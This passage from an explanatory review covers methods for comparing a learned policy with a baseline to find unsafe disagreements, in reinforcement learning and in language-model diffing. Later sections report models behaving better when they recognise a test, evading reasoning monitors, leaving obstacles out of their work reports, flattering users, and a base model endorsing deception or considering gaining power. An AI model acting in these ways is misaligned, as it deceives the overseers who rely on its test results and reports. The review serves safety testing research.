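where e(s, a) is the optimistic estimate after taking action a. The method asks the policy what it would do in the highest-ranked states, removes the actions it did not choose from the model, and recalculates everything.

In the robot example, the fork has an importance of 0 because both corridors lead to the same ramp. At the ramp, rolling down slowly is completely safe and rolling down fast is at best 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 97% safe, so the importance is 0.03. In a skid, steering is 70% safe and braking is 20% safe, so the importance is 0.50.

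| What the method knows | Safety from skid | Safety from ramp or fork |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 20–70% | 92–100% |
| the policy brakes in a skid | 20% | 92–100% |
| it also rolls down the ramp fast | 20% | 92% |

After the first answer, the importance of the ramp rises from 0.03 to 0.08, because a skid is now known to be more dangerous. In this way, the method works backwards from a hazard to the decisions that lead to it. The second answer determines the exact probability for every state, so no query about the fork is needed. The policy would fail a 95% safety requirement from the fork. A 90% requirement could have been verified from there without any queries, because even the pessimistic estimate is 92%.

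Pranger and colleagues tested this on a small grid with 196 states, in which an agent has to reach a goal without slipping into lava. They first tested a policy trained from a single starting point. By checking only 33 of its decisions, they determined exactly where it was safe (from 145 states) and unsafe (from 51). When they checked decisions in random order, using the same model, they needed nearly all 196. A second policy, trained from many starting points, was safe from every state where safety was possible.

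In a drone model with 25,517 states, a policy had to have at least a 95% probability of avoiding buildings. Ranking the states cut the time to test one policy from about 30 minutes to less than five. The policies for calm and moderate wind were safe in every state where any policy could be. The policies for the two strongest wind settings were unsafe in 15 and 775 states where safe behaviour was possible. Random testing also found failures at these settings, but it could not show which were avoidable.

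For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, researchers grouped similar important states and tested only a fifth of each group. If one tested state failed, they marked the whole group as unsafe. With an average of 25 states per group, this reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five. However, the result is no longer a proof, because a group can contain a dangerous state that nobody tested. Even without groups, the proof depends on the accuracy of the model.

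*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) sorts states into four kinds. In a safe state, every action carries an acceptable risk. In a critical state, only some actions do, and in a dangerous state, none do. In an unsafe state, the failure has already happened. The paper uses these categories to explain the decisions of a shield, a program that blocks risky actions. A tester could also use them to sort disagreements and look at the critical states first.

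Selecting disagreements by risk would need a strict threshold. Rieder and colleagues calculate an action's risk assuming that the safest possible actions follow it. On that assumption, rolling down the ramp fast has a 3% risk, so a 5% threshold would count it as safe. But the learned policy brakes in a skid, which raises the actual risk to 8%. A shield would force the robot to steer instead. Without a shield, a tester using the 5% threshold would overlook the ramp.

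*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) applies a related idea to language models that explain a policy's decisions. It checks claims such as "this action is unsafe" against exact values from a model of the environment, and uses a ranking of states to decide which claims to test first.

### Choosing disagreements for people to review

The methods described so far need a model of the environment and define failure in advance. If people are going to judge the behaviour themselves, someone has to choose what to show them. An earlier method, HIGHLIGHTS, makes a short video of one policy in the states where its best action is much better than its second best. HIGHLIGHTS is less useful for comparing two good policies, because both may treat the same states as important and behave the same way in them.

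Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, therefore developed the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm, which looks directly for places where two policies differ:

1. One policy, the leader, controls the simulation. At every step, the algorithm also asks the other policy, the disagreer, what it would do.
2. If the answers differ, the disagreer takes over for a few steps and the algorithm records where it ends up.
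3. The simulation returns to the disagreement state, and the leader continues from there.
4. After ten simulations, the policies swap roles and the process starts again, because the leader determines which situations come up.
5. The algorithm scores every pair of paths and shows the five highest-scoring pairs as short videos, leaving out those that overlap too much.

The score uses the policies' Q-values. Q(s, a) is a policy's own estimate of the total reward it will collect after taking action a in state s. The two policies may use different scales, so the algorithm first converts each policy's values to a range from 0 to 1:

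Q′(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

The value that a policy gives to a state is its highest Q′ there. V(s) is the sum of the two policies' values, so it lies between 0 and 2. If the leader is in state s_L and the disagreer in state s_D when the recording ends, the score is

score = | V(s_L) − V(s_D) |

Comparing the final states of the paths filters out disagreements that soon stop mattering, such as whether to overtake a car on the left or the right. Suppose the two policies assign values of 0.9 and 0.8 to the leader's final state, and 0.3 and 0.2 to the disagreer's. The sums are 1.7 and 0.5, so the score is their difference, 1.2.

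But suppose each policy gives its own final state a value of 0.9 and the other's 0.3. Both sums are 1.2, so the score is zero, although the policies strongly disagree about which result is better. This is a serious drawback for safety testing because a learned policy that doesn't recognise a danger may give that state a high value, which can cancel out the baseline's low value and hide the disagreement. The algorithm also needs Q-values from both policies, but a set of hand-written rules has none.

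Amitai and Amir tested the algorithm in two studies with people recruited online. In the first, 74 participants watched policies play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and chose the better policy in each of three pairs. The policies had average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Each participant saw videos made by either DISAGREEMENTS or HIGHLIGHTS. Those who saw DISAGREEMENTS videos chose correctly significantly more often for all three pairs, including the pair with the closest scores (p = 0.018). One HIGHLIGHTS video seems to have misled people because it showed the best policy jumping back and forth between logs, which looked indecisive.

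In the second study, 45 participants watched DISAGREEMENTS and HIGHLIGHTS videos of policies driving on a motorway. They then judged which policy gave more weight to factors such as speed or distance from other cars. Participants did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS for one pair of policies (p = 0.014), but mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS video happened to show one of the policies only in the bottom lane. They did slightly worse with DISAGREEMENTS on one question about the other pair, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants had no clear preference between the two methods.

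The first study is good evidence that people compare policies better when they see them diverge from the same situation. Part of the benefit may come from seeing both policies on one screen, since HIGHLIGHTS showed them in separate videos. Neither study asked participants to spot a dangerous decision, which a safety reviewer would have to do.

### Differences in ability and in preference

Gajcin and colleagues point out that two competent policies may simply want different things. They collect disagreements in the same way as Amitai and Amir, and classify one as a matter of preference if it meets three conditions:

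- The policies are, on average, very confident in their choices.
- They value the disagreement state about equally.
- Ten steps later, each is about equally satisfied with where its own choice has led.

If one policy meets its own objective much less well than the other does, the disagreement probably comes from a lack of ability. Gajcin and colleagues tested the conditions by comparing a cautious baseline, which slows down and merges behind another car, with four policies whose reward put increasing weight on making progress.

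| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the baseline | Matters of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The first policy also merged behind the other car, while the remaining three sped up and merged in front. The conditions therefore identified a difference in driving style that the total number of disagreements did not show. The conditions identified no matters of preference between policies trained in the same way, or between a trained policy and one that had barely learned the task.

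A safety tester should not dismiss a disagreement just because it is a matter of preference. Each policy rates the result by its own reward, so a policy trained with little weight on distance may rate a near miss as acceptable. When the baseline is a cautious driver, the 927 preference cases are probably the ones to examine first.

### Disagreements that change what happens next

Another way to shorten the list is to drop disagreements that have no effect on the next state. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) describes a contrastive explanation as listing a policy's actions only where they differ from those of a policy the user already knows. Such a list can still contain many differences that don't matter. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) gives the example of two robots that always do the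 opposite of each other but keep alternating, so a person watching would see little difference.

*Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2022) keeps only "diverging states". In the simplest case, these are states where the two policies choose different actions and those actions lead to different next states. If chance is involved, the method compares the most likely actions and next states. It also keeps a state if the most likely results are the same but their probabilities differ by more than a chosen threshold. In an 11-state example, this leaves two states.

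The method then groups similar diverging states and describes each group with a simple rule. This produces explanations such as "going north instead of east in this area, and then east instead of south in that one, earns more reward but means less time in the area you wanted to stay in". The user can choose which effects to include. Yao and colleagues give the example of a doctor treating low blood pressure, who may also want to know how a new treatment policy affects a patient's breathing and mobility. Their method can also search for a better policy that makes only a few changes. It limits the average number of changes per run, whereas Jain and colleagues limit the largest number in any run.

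The medical example is only an illustration, and Yao and colleagues ran their experiments on the 11-state problem and a simple navigation task. An earlier paper that shares an author, *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), used real records of 11,739 intensive care stays. In that study, the disagreements are between doctors. A moment in a patient's treatment is a decision point if at least two treatments were each given in 20 or more similar cases. The options were no treatment, fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure, or both fluids and drugs.

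Zhang and colleagues sorted the decision points into 33 groups and calculated a recommended treatment for each. With so few groups, specialists could discuss every recommendation and consider whether it made sense or came from a misleading pattern in the data. For example, a drug can look harmful because doctors gave it mainly to sicker patients. The recommendations were mostly close to what doctors already did.

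The specialists never see moments when nearly all doctors did the same thing. This is sensible, because the records contain little evidence about the alternatives. But if all doctors make the same mistake, the method can't find it.

### How the rankings differ

These methods can treat the three disagreements in the robot example very differently. For the DISAGREEMENTS scores, suppose the dock has a value of 1 and a crash has a value of 0 under both policies, and the recording is long enough to include one or the other.

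| Method | Fork | Ramp | Skid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault analysis | no fault | fault | already unsafe |
| Importance, first round | 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| DISAGREEMENTS score | usually 0 | 2 in 8% of recordings, otherwise 0 | 2 in 62% of recordings, otherwise 0 |
| Diverging state | yes | only if the threshold is below 0.1 | yes |

The fork's score can also be 2 if the recording continues past the ramp and the learned policy crashes after the ramp, which would attribute the crash to the wrong decision.

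The learned policy crashes in 8% of runs. Correcting its choice at the fork would not change that rate, correcting it in the skid would reduce the rate to 3%, and correcting it at the ramp would reduce it to zero. The ramp is the best place for a repair, but only fault analysis ranks it first. The importance ranking puts the skid first because it doesn't account for how rarely the robot skids. This omission is reasonable when deciding what to query the policy about next, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to what to fix first.

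DISAGREEMENTS could miss the ramp by chance. With ten simulations led by each policy, the learned policy goes down the ramp 20 times and has about a 19% chance (0.92²⁰) of never crashing. The diverging-state method could drop the ramp because the most likely next state is the dock whether the robot rolls fast or slowly, and the probabilities differ by only 0.1. It would keep the fork because the corridors are different places, even though they are equally safe.

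Fault analysis would do worse if skids were extremely rare or if rolling down slowly also carried a small risk. In general, how much a disagreement hurts performance depends on how often the state comes up, as *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) shows, and on how much worse the chosen action is, as *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) shows.

The choice also depends on which models and data the tester has. Fault analysis requires a list of possible outcomes for each action, and importance-driven testing also requires their probabilities. DISAGREEMENTS can work with only a simulator and two sets of Q-values, and Zhang and colleagues needed only past records. A tester with a good model can use fault analysis or importance-driven testing to find dangerous decisions, then show the resulting paths side by side to someone who knows the task.

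## How does the comparison work for language models?

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the prompt, and its action is the text it writes. Language models are far too large for the tools that prove two controllers equivalent, so testers compare the models' answers or look for differences inside the models. Researchers call both approaches model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare model diffing to the version control software that shows programmers which lines have changed, so they don't have to reread the whole program.

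### When the action is text

A tester can check directly whether two advisories from a collision avoidance system are the same, but two answers from language models nearly always differ in wording, whether or not they differ in meaning. "Yes, that's safe" and "You can go ahead without worrying" have no words in common, while a single "not" can turn good advice into bad. The tester therefore has to compare the meaning of thousands of answers, and in practice uses another language model to do it.

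Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, gave one unchanged model the same 150 maths problems ten times. Its score ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, a gap of seven problems. In 22% of the pairs of runs, the scores differed by at least 3 points, which a tester could easily have mistaken for a change in the model. A paired test, which compares two runs problem by problem, showed no significant difference in any pair.

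The baseline is less trustworthy than most in earlier sections. It is usually either the previous version of the model, as in the comparisons of driving software, or the same model before some extra training. Nobody has proved it safe, and its developers may know only some of its faults.

### From answers to hypotheses

The simplest methods need only the models' outputs, so outsiders can use them on a model whose internals are secret. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a pipeline of this kind:

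1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. A third language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
3. The software replaces the models' names with a placeholder and groups differences that have similar meanings. Because of the placeholder, "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up in the same group.
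4. The third model summarises each group in one testable sentence, called a hypothesis.
5. The software looks up which model each difference in the group originally described. If at least 65% of them name the same model, the hypothesis is that this model shows the behaviour more. Otherwise the software drops the group.
6. A judge, which is also a language model, tests the hypotheses on answers to 500 new prompts. For each prompt it sees both answers in random order and picks the one that fits the hypothesis better, or neither. It doesn't know which model the hypothesis is about.

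The new prompts guard against patterns that appeared in the first 1,000 by chance. The first score, frequency, is the share of these prompts for which the judge picks one of the answers. The second, accuracy, is the share of those picks that match the model named in the hypothesis, so guessing would give 50%.

Earlier work had combined the two into a single score, which is equivalent to

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

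Kempf and colleagues object that this hides the important distinction between how often a behaviour appears and how reliably it identifies the right model. A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears in every case and identifies the right model only 55% of the time.

One of their experiments compared Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, with a copy that had received extra training on risky financial advice. Such comparisons matter for safety because this kind of training can make a model behave badly on other subjects too. The last column of the table gives the results of applying the combined formula to three of the hypotheses.

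| The retrained model… | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
| makes up facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 |
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |

A tester who sorted these differences by combined score would reach the harmful advice last. It came up in response to only 17 of the 500 test prompts, but the judge attributed it to the retrained model every time.

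Three other language models also rated how interesting each hypothesis would be if true, from 1 to 5. They gave 2.67 to the hypothesis about harmful advice and 3.33 to the one about made-up facts. Another method produced a differently worded hypothesis about potentially harmful advice, which got 4.33. The ratings seem to depend heavily on wording, so they are not a safe way to decide which differences to ignore.

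### Comparison with a feature-based method

The other method used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often recognise what a feature stands for, such as legal language or a list of ingredients. Kempf and colleagues fed the prompts and answers to a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, and counted how often each feature was active for each model's answers. A language model then turned the features with the largest differences into hypotheses. The features belong to the model that reads the answers, so this method also works without access to the internals of the two models being compared.

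Neither method was clearly better. In the Qwen experiment and another with a retrained model, both methods averaged above 87% accuracy. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the feature-based method was more accurate, at 72.3% against 63.4%. Both methods received low average ratings for interest, between 1.8 and 2.7.

The methods differed most clearly in how general their hypotheses were. On a scale from 1 (single words or symbols) to 5 (broad patterns of behaviour), the simple method averaged 3.8 to 4.3 and the feature-based method 2.4 to 3.5. For example, both detected that the newer Gemini version used more tables, but the simple method described this as using tables to organise information and the feature-based method as using more "|" and "-" characters. A direct count confirmed that tables had become more common, rising from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%. In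 the Qwen experiment, only the simple method detected that the retrained model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens (words or parts of words) to 68.

Both methods failed when the difference was hidden. Kempf and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemma model that some of them had previously helped train to assume that the user is a woman. The methods detected shorter and more repetitive answers, which were real side effects of the training, but neither detected a difference involving gender.

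The model did assume the user was female when asked what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing this assumption. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers from each model for each of these prompts. Both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judge was also inconsistent: two answers about packing for Morocco gave nearly identical advice on modest dress, "especially for women", but it flagged the assumption in only one.

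The probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens can contain more information than the answers alone. Kempf and colleagues gave both Gemini versions the same partly written answer and looked for places where their probabilities for the next token differed most. They scored each place in this open-loop comparison by

KL / (H₁ + H₂)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. H₁ and H₂ measure how spread out each model's probabilities are, so the score is highest where each model puts most of its probability on a different token. The researchers then had each model continue the text from those places 20 times. The differences were mostly in formatting, such as one dollar sign or two around a formula. By contrast, *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that small shifts in token probabilities can reveal what a model's extra training was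 about, even on unrelated text.

### Finding side effects with error control

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compares a model before and after a deliberate change, such as extra training or an edit to its weights. A tester who checks many hypotheses will find some that pass by luck, so the method is designed to limit these false alarms.

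The method first groups prompts by topic, so that both models face the same kind of situation. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one hypothesis about how the models differ. A second language model, the discriminator, then reads the hypothesis and a single new answer, without being told which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model rather than the other. A Mann–Whitney U test then checks whether one model's answers tend to score higher than the other's, as the hypothesis predicts.

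With 135 hypotheses and the usual 5% threshold, about seven would pass by chance even if the models were identical. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m hypotheses by p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real difference. It then finds the last position k at which

p ≤ 0.05 × k / m

and accepts every hypothesis up to that position. With 135 hypotheses, the limit rises from about 0.0004 for the first to 0.05 for the last. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false alarms.

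To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction, using only prompts about other topics. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis described the persona. Nearly all topics produced an accepted hypothesis, but on average only 65% produced one that described the persona. Hypotheses from the other topics usually described a related but less specific trait. An accepted hypothesis therefore helps to tell the models apart, but it may not correctly describe what changed.

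Pope and colleagues then studied three real changes with three sets of prompts. Persona contains statements about personality and values, BOLD contains the openings of texts about people and other subjects, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the number of accepted hypotheses, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
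|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The first change was to train a Llama model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. As expected, the new model reasoned step by step. It also rejected harmful requests more consistently and was more supportive of human oversight, while the original sometimes endorsed deception or considered gaining power. Judging by their answers, the original model, which was the baseline, was less safe than the new one.

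The second change altered ten facts by editing a model's weights directly. A conventional test of the model's values, which looks only at the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", showed almost no effect. But in longer answers, the edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it justified harm more often. The political drift probably spilled over from the edits, which included facts about such places, such as one whose answer was the Albanian capital, Tirana. The shift in values is harder to explain.

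The third change was meant to make a model forget Harry Potter. The pipeline found no differences on the Persona prompts, which shows that it doesn't invent them whenever a tester asks for them. On the BOLD prompts, the changed model more often left blanks or got facts wrong. The effect was mild. Even with the best hypothesis, the discriminator would correctly rank a pair of answers, one from each model, only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

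The method costs only about 9 cents per hypothesis, or $18 for all 200 in one run. Its results depend on the choice of prompts and on the discriminator, which is an imperfect language model. It also evaluates only single replies, so it would miss a difference that develops over a long conversation.

### Crosscoders

Comparing the models' answers can't reveal a difference that doesn't show up in those answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that standard behaviour-based safety measures are not robust against a model that deceives its testers. Looking at the model's internal activity might help, but they think it is unclear whether current methods are good enough.

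Crosscoders are one way to compare the internals of two models. When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A crosscoder is a separate network that receives the activations of two models reading the same text. It has to rebuild both lists from a single set of features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature has one direction in model A's activations and another in model B's. If d_A and d_B are the lengths of these directions, the ratio

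d_A / (d_A + d_B)

shows where the feature is used. A ratio of 0.5 means that it contributes equally to both models, and a ratio near 1 means that it contributes almost only to model A.

The standard design tends to miss differences because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations improves the result twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The 500 features most specific to Llama had an average ratio of only 0.89, so even these helped somewhat to reconstruct Qwen's activations.

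Their own design, the dedicated feature crosscoder, reserves some features exclusively for model A and some exclusively for model B, and lets both models use the rest. They first tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. It found more of these 102 than the standard design, especially when it had fewer features than there were concepts, but it usually produced more false positives too. They accept this because overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

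For the real models, the crosscoder was trained on 100 million matched pairs of activations. Its features were then checked by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model generates text and observing how the text changes.

One feature found only in Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it produce propaganda, and weakening the feature made it give a more truthful answer. A feature found only in Llama made it assert American superiority. Steering with either feature had almost no effect on the other model.

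In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. The model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich when they strengthened the feature. It stopped refusing requests for copyrighted texts when they weakened it, but it mostly made the texts up. This is the best evidence that the method can find features nobody was looking for, because the researchers hadn't known about this one, whereas earlier research had led them to expect the political features.

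Most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to a single model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the crosscoder to produce a list of candidates, which people then verify by steering and other tests. The list also varies between training runs. In three runs with the same settings, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American one only twice. A feature found only in Qwen also doesn't mean that Llama lacks the concept, because Llama may encode just as much about the party's positions in a different way.

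A more serious problem for comparing versions is that the method struggled in preliminary experiments when one model was a retrained copy of the other, which is the most common case for a developer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores another approach to this case, which tries to translate the difference between the two models' activations directly into words. The reasoning is that harmful tendencies usually enter during the extra training, so they should show up in what that training changed.

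### Fixed tests and open-ended comparison

Developers typically compare versions of a language model by running the same tests on each. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026 (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). According to the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the models, both performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

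An open-ended comparison on WildChat prompts would probably have missed this, because ordinary chatbot questions rarely involve a long task where the model could hit an obstacle. The fixed tests also made the result easy to interpret, because their designers had decided in advance that leaving out an obstacle was bad. Model diffing shows only that two models differ, so somebody still has to judge which behaviour is better. But a fixed test can find only the kind of problem it was designed for. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing might have caught the excessive flattery in a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release.

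In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) tested language models whose weights had been compressed to save memory, as most widely used models are. The compressed models still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased answers to multiple-choice questions, but 24 to 27% of their answers to open questions contained stereotypes. The multiple-choice questions therefore missed a problem, but there is only weak evidence that compression caused it, because the rate of stereotyped answers barely changed with the amount of compression. Ferrara also notes that any trend depends on which language model does the scoring.

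### Rare behaviours and models that recognise a test

Ordinary prompts are a poor way to find rare behaviours. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 prompts, a tester who tries 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Even then, one example is unlikely to form its own group in the pipeline. Larger samples help, but targeted prompts can help more. The question about wedding clothes revealed the gender assumption that 1,000 ordinary prompts had not. To write a targeted prompt, though, the tester must already suspect the behaviour. Pope and colleagues propose having the software choose new prompts in areas where the models already seem to differ, much as the search for aircraft encounters concentrated on promising openings.

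Another problem is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does in real use. This can make a comparison of two versions misleading even if both take the same tests. Suppose the old model acts improperly in 4% of the tasks it believes to be real and the new model in 8%, and that neither does so when it recognises a test. If the old model recognises 20% of the tests and the new one 60%, both will act improperly in 3.2% of the tests, so the comparison will not show that the new model's rate on tasks it believes to be real has doubled.

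The effect could matter for the GPT-6.2 results, because the system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on increasingly misleading tests mean that safety is getting worse. That is possible, but to confirm it we would also need to know how much the models' behaviour changes when they notice a test.

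Testers can check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it recognises a test, but a model may recognise one without writing that down. The written reasoning may also become less reliable as evidence. OpenAI warns in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. It based this finding largely on tests in which it told the models to try. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors than its predecessor.

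Internal comparisons may be more useful here. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of evaluations developed during training. If a newer version recognises tests more often, testers have reason to distrust an unchanged score and to compare the versions again on tasks that look more like real use.

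## What does disagreement reveal about risk?

Comparing the policies produces a list of disagreements, but whether to use the learned policy depends on how often it will fail. A few results from probability theory relate the disagreements to the failure rate.

### A bound from shared randomness

Suppose a tester gives both runs the same starting state and the same random draws, as in the ACAS X search. If the policies never disagree, the runs are identical from start to finish and end the same way. The learned policy can therefore fail where the baseline succeeds only in an episode that contains a disagreement, which gives a simple bound:

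P(learned policy fails) ≤ P(baseline fails) + P(disagreement)

If the baseline fails in 1 episode in 100,000 and the policies disagree in 2% of episodes, the learned policy fails in at most 2.001% of all episodes.

A tester can check for disagreements using a log of the baseline's drives, without putting the learned policy in control or knowing which action was right in any state. The two policies' runs are the same up to the first disagreement, so the baseline's run is enough to show whether one occurs. The tester computes the learned policy's action in each logged state and counts the drives with at least one difference. This open-loop check doesn't show which disagreements would end in a crash, but the count is an upper limit on how many drives could crash because of one, provided that the logged drives are typical of those the learned policy will face.

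If the policies choose actions at random, they must share those random draws too. Suppose the baseline turns left 50% of the time and the learned policy 60%. The tester can draw one random number between 0 and 1, then have the baseline turn left if the number is below 0.5 and the learned policy turn left if the number is below 0.6. The two then disagree only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens 10% of the time. With separate draws, they would disagree 50% of the time, as would two copies of the baseline.

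The bound is often very loose. The network that controlled the power converter almost never matched its baseline exactly, so nearly every episode would count as a disagreement and the bound would say nothing. To get a better figure, the tester also has to find out how disagreements end:

P(only the learned policy fails) = P(disagreement) × P(only the learned policy fails, given a disagreement)

If 2% of episodes contain a disagreement and 1 in 500 of those ends in a failure that the baseline avoids, then the learned policy causes such a failure in 0.02 × 0.002, or 4 in 100,000, of all episodes. The simple bound of 2% is 500 times higher because it counts every episode with a disagreement as a failure.

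### The performance difference lemma

An episode can contain many disagreements, and it helps to know how much each one adds to the risk. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a formula for this, now called the performance difference lemma. For a baseline π and another policy π̃, it is

η(π̃) − η(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

Here η is a policy's expected reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The advantage A(s, a) is how much more reward the system would collect by taking action a in state s and then following the baseline than by following the baseline from s onward. E is the average over the states π̃ visits and the actions it takes there.

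*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a version for episodes of fixed length, which suits testing better. If a failure costs one point and nothing else counts, and both policies are deterministic, it becomes

P(learned policy fails) − P(baseline fails) = Σₜ Σₛ dₜ(s) × [F(s, L(s)) − F(s, B(s))]

L(s) and B(s) are the actions that the learned policy and the baseline choose in state s. F(s, a) is the probability of failure if the system takes action a in state s and the baseline makes every later decision. dₜ(s) is the probability that the learned policy is in state s at step t. The added risk depends on how often the learned policy reaches each state where the two disagree and how much worse its choice is there. States where the policies agree contribute nothing, because the bracket is zero.

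The formula can be derived by switching from the baseline to the learned policy one decision at a time. Suppose the learned policy makes the first k decisions and the baseline makes the rest, so that k = 0 gives the baseline and k equal to the episode length gives the learned policy. Raising k by one switches one decision from the baseline to the learned policy. This changes the risk by the bracketed amount, averaged over the states that the learned policy reaches after its first k decisions. These changes add up to the difference in risk between the two policies.

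In the earlier delivery robot example, the robot skids in 10% of runs under the learned policy. The learned policy then brakes, which carries an 80% risk of a crash, while the baseline would steer, which carries a 30% risk. The baseline never fails if it controls the robot from the fork onward.

| Place | How often the learned policy gets there | Extra risk of its choice | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
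| Fork | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| Skid | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The extra risk at the ramp is only 3% because the formula has the baseline take over after that one decision, and the baseline would steer out of a skid. The contributions add up to 8%, the learned policy's actual failure rate.

A single contribution can be misleading, though, because it depends on what the baseline could do next. In the braking example, at 20 m/s, the learned policy drives past the last point from which the gentler baseline could stop. The formula adds a guaranteed crash there, then subtracts it once the learned policy has braked hard enough for the baseline to finish the stop. The total is correctly zero, but a tester who looked only at the first contribution would report a dangerous decision.

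### Whose states the tester samples

The formula's weights come from how often the learned policy visits each state. The robot never skids in the baseline's runs, so a tester who takes the weights from those runs loses the last row of the table and estimates the added risk at 3% instead of 8%. Kakade and Langford call this problem a measure mismatch. They suggest starting episodes from a more even spread of states, and their bound includes the largest ratio between how often the policy of interest visits a state and how often the sample contains it. Their result concerns the gap to the best possible policy, but the same reasoning applies here. If the learned policy visits some states up to 20 times as often as they appear in the sample, the added risk could be up to 20 times the estimate from the sample. If the sample contains no skids, there is no such limit.

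The baseline's runs can still give the right answer if the learned policy finishes them. The lemma holds for any two policies, so the tester can swap their roles, weighting by the baseline's visits and letting the learned policy make the later decisions. For the robot, rolling down fast and then braking in any skid has a risk of 8%, and rolling down slowly has none, so this method attributes the whole 8% to the choice of speed on the ramp. The error comes from combining the baseline's visits with the baseline's recoveries.

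The compounding error in the driving models is a similar problem. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses it for imitation learning, in which a policy learns from an expert's recorded decisions. The paper's bound on how much worse the policy can do than the expert grows with the square of the episode's length.

Suppose a learned policy disagrees with the expert in one in a million of the states the expert visits, and each episode has 1,000 steps. About one episode in 1,000 then contains a disagreement. After that, the policy may be in states unlike any in its training data, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. On average about 500 steps remain, so the policy could average 0.5 wrong steps per episode, compared with 0.001 on the expert's own states. Doubling the episode length quadruples this worst-case average, because it doubles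 both the chance of a first error and the number of steps left after it.

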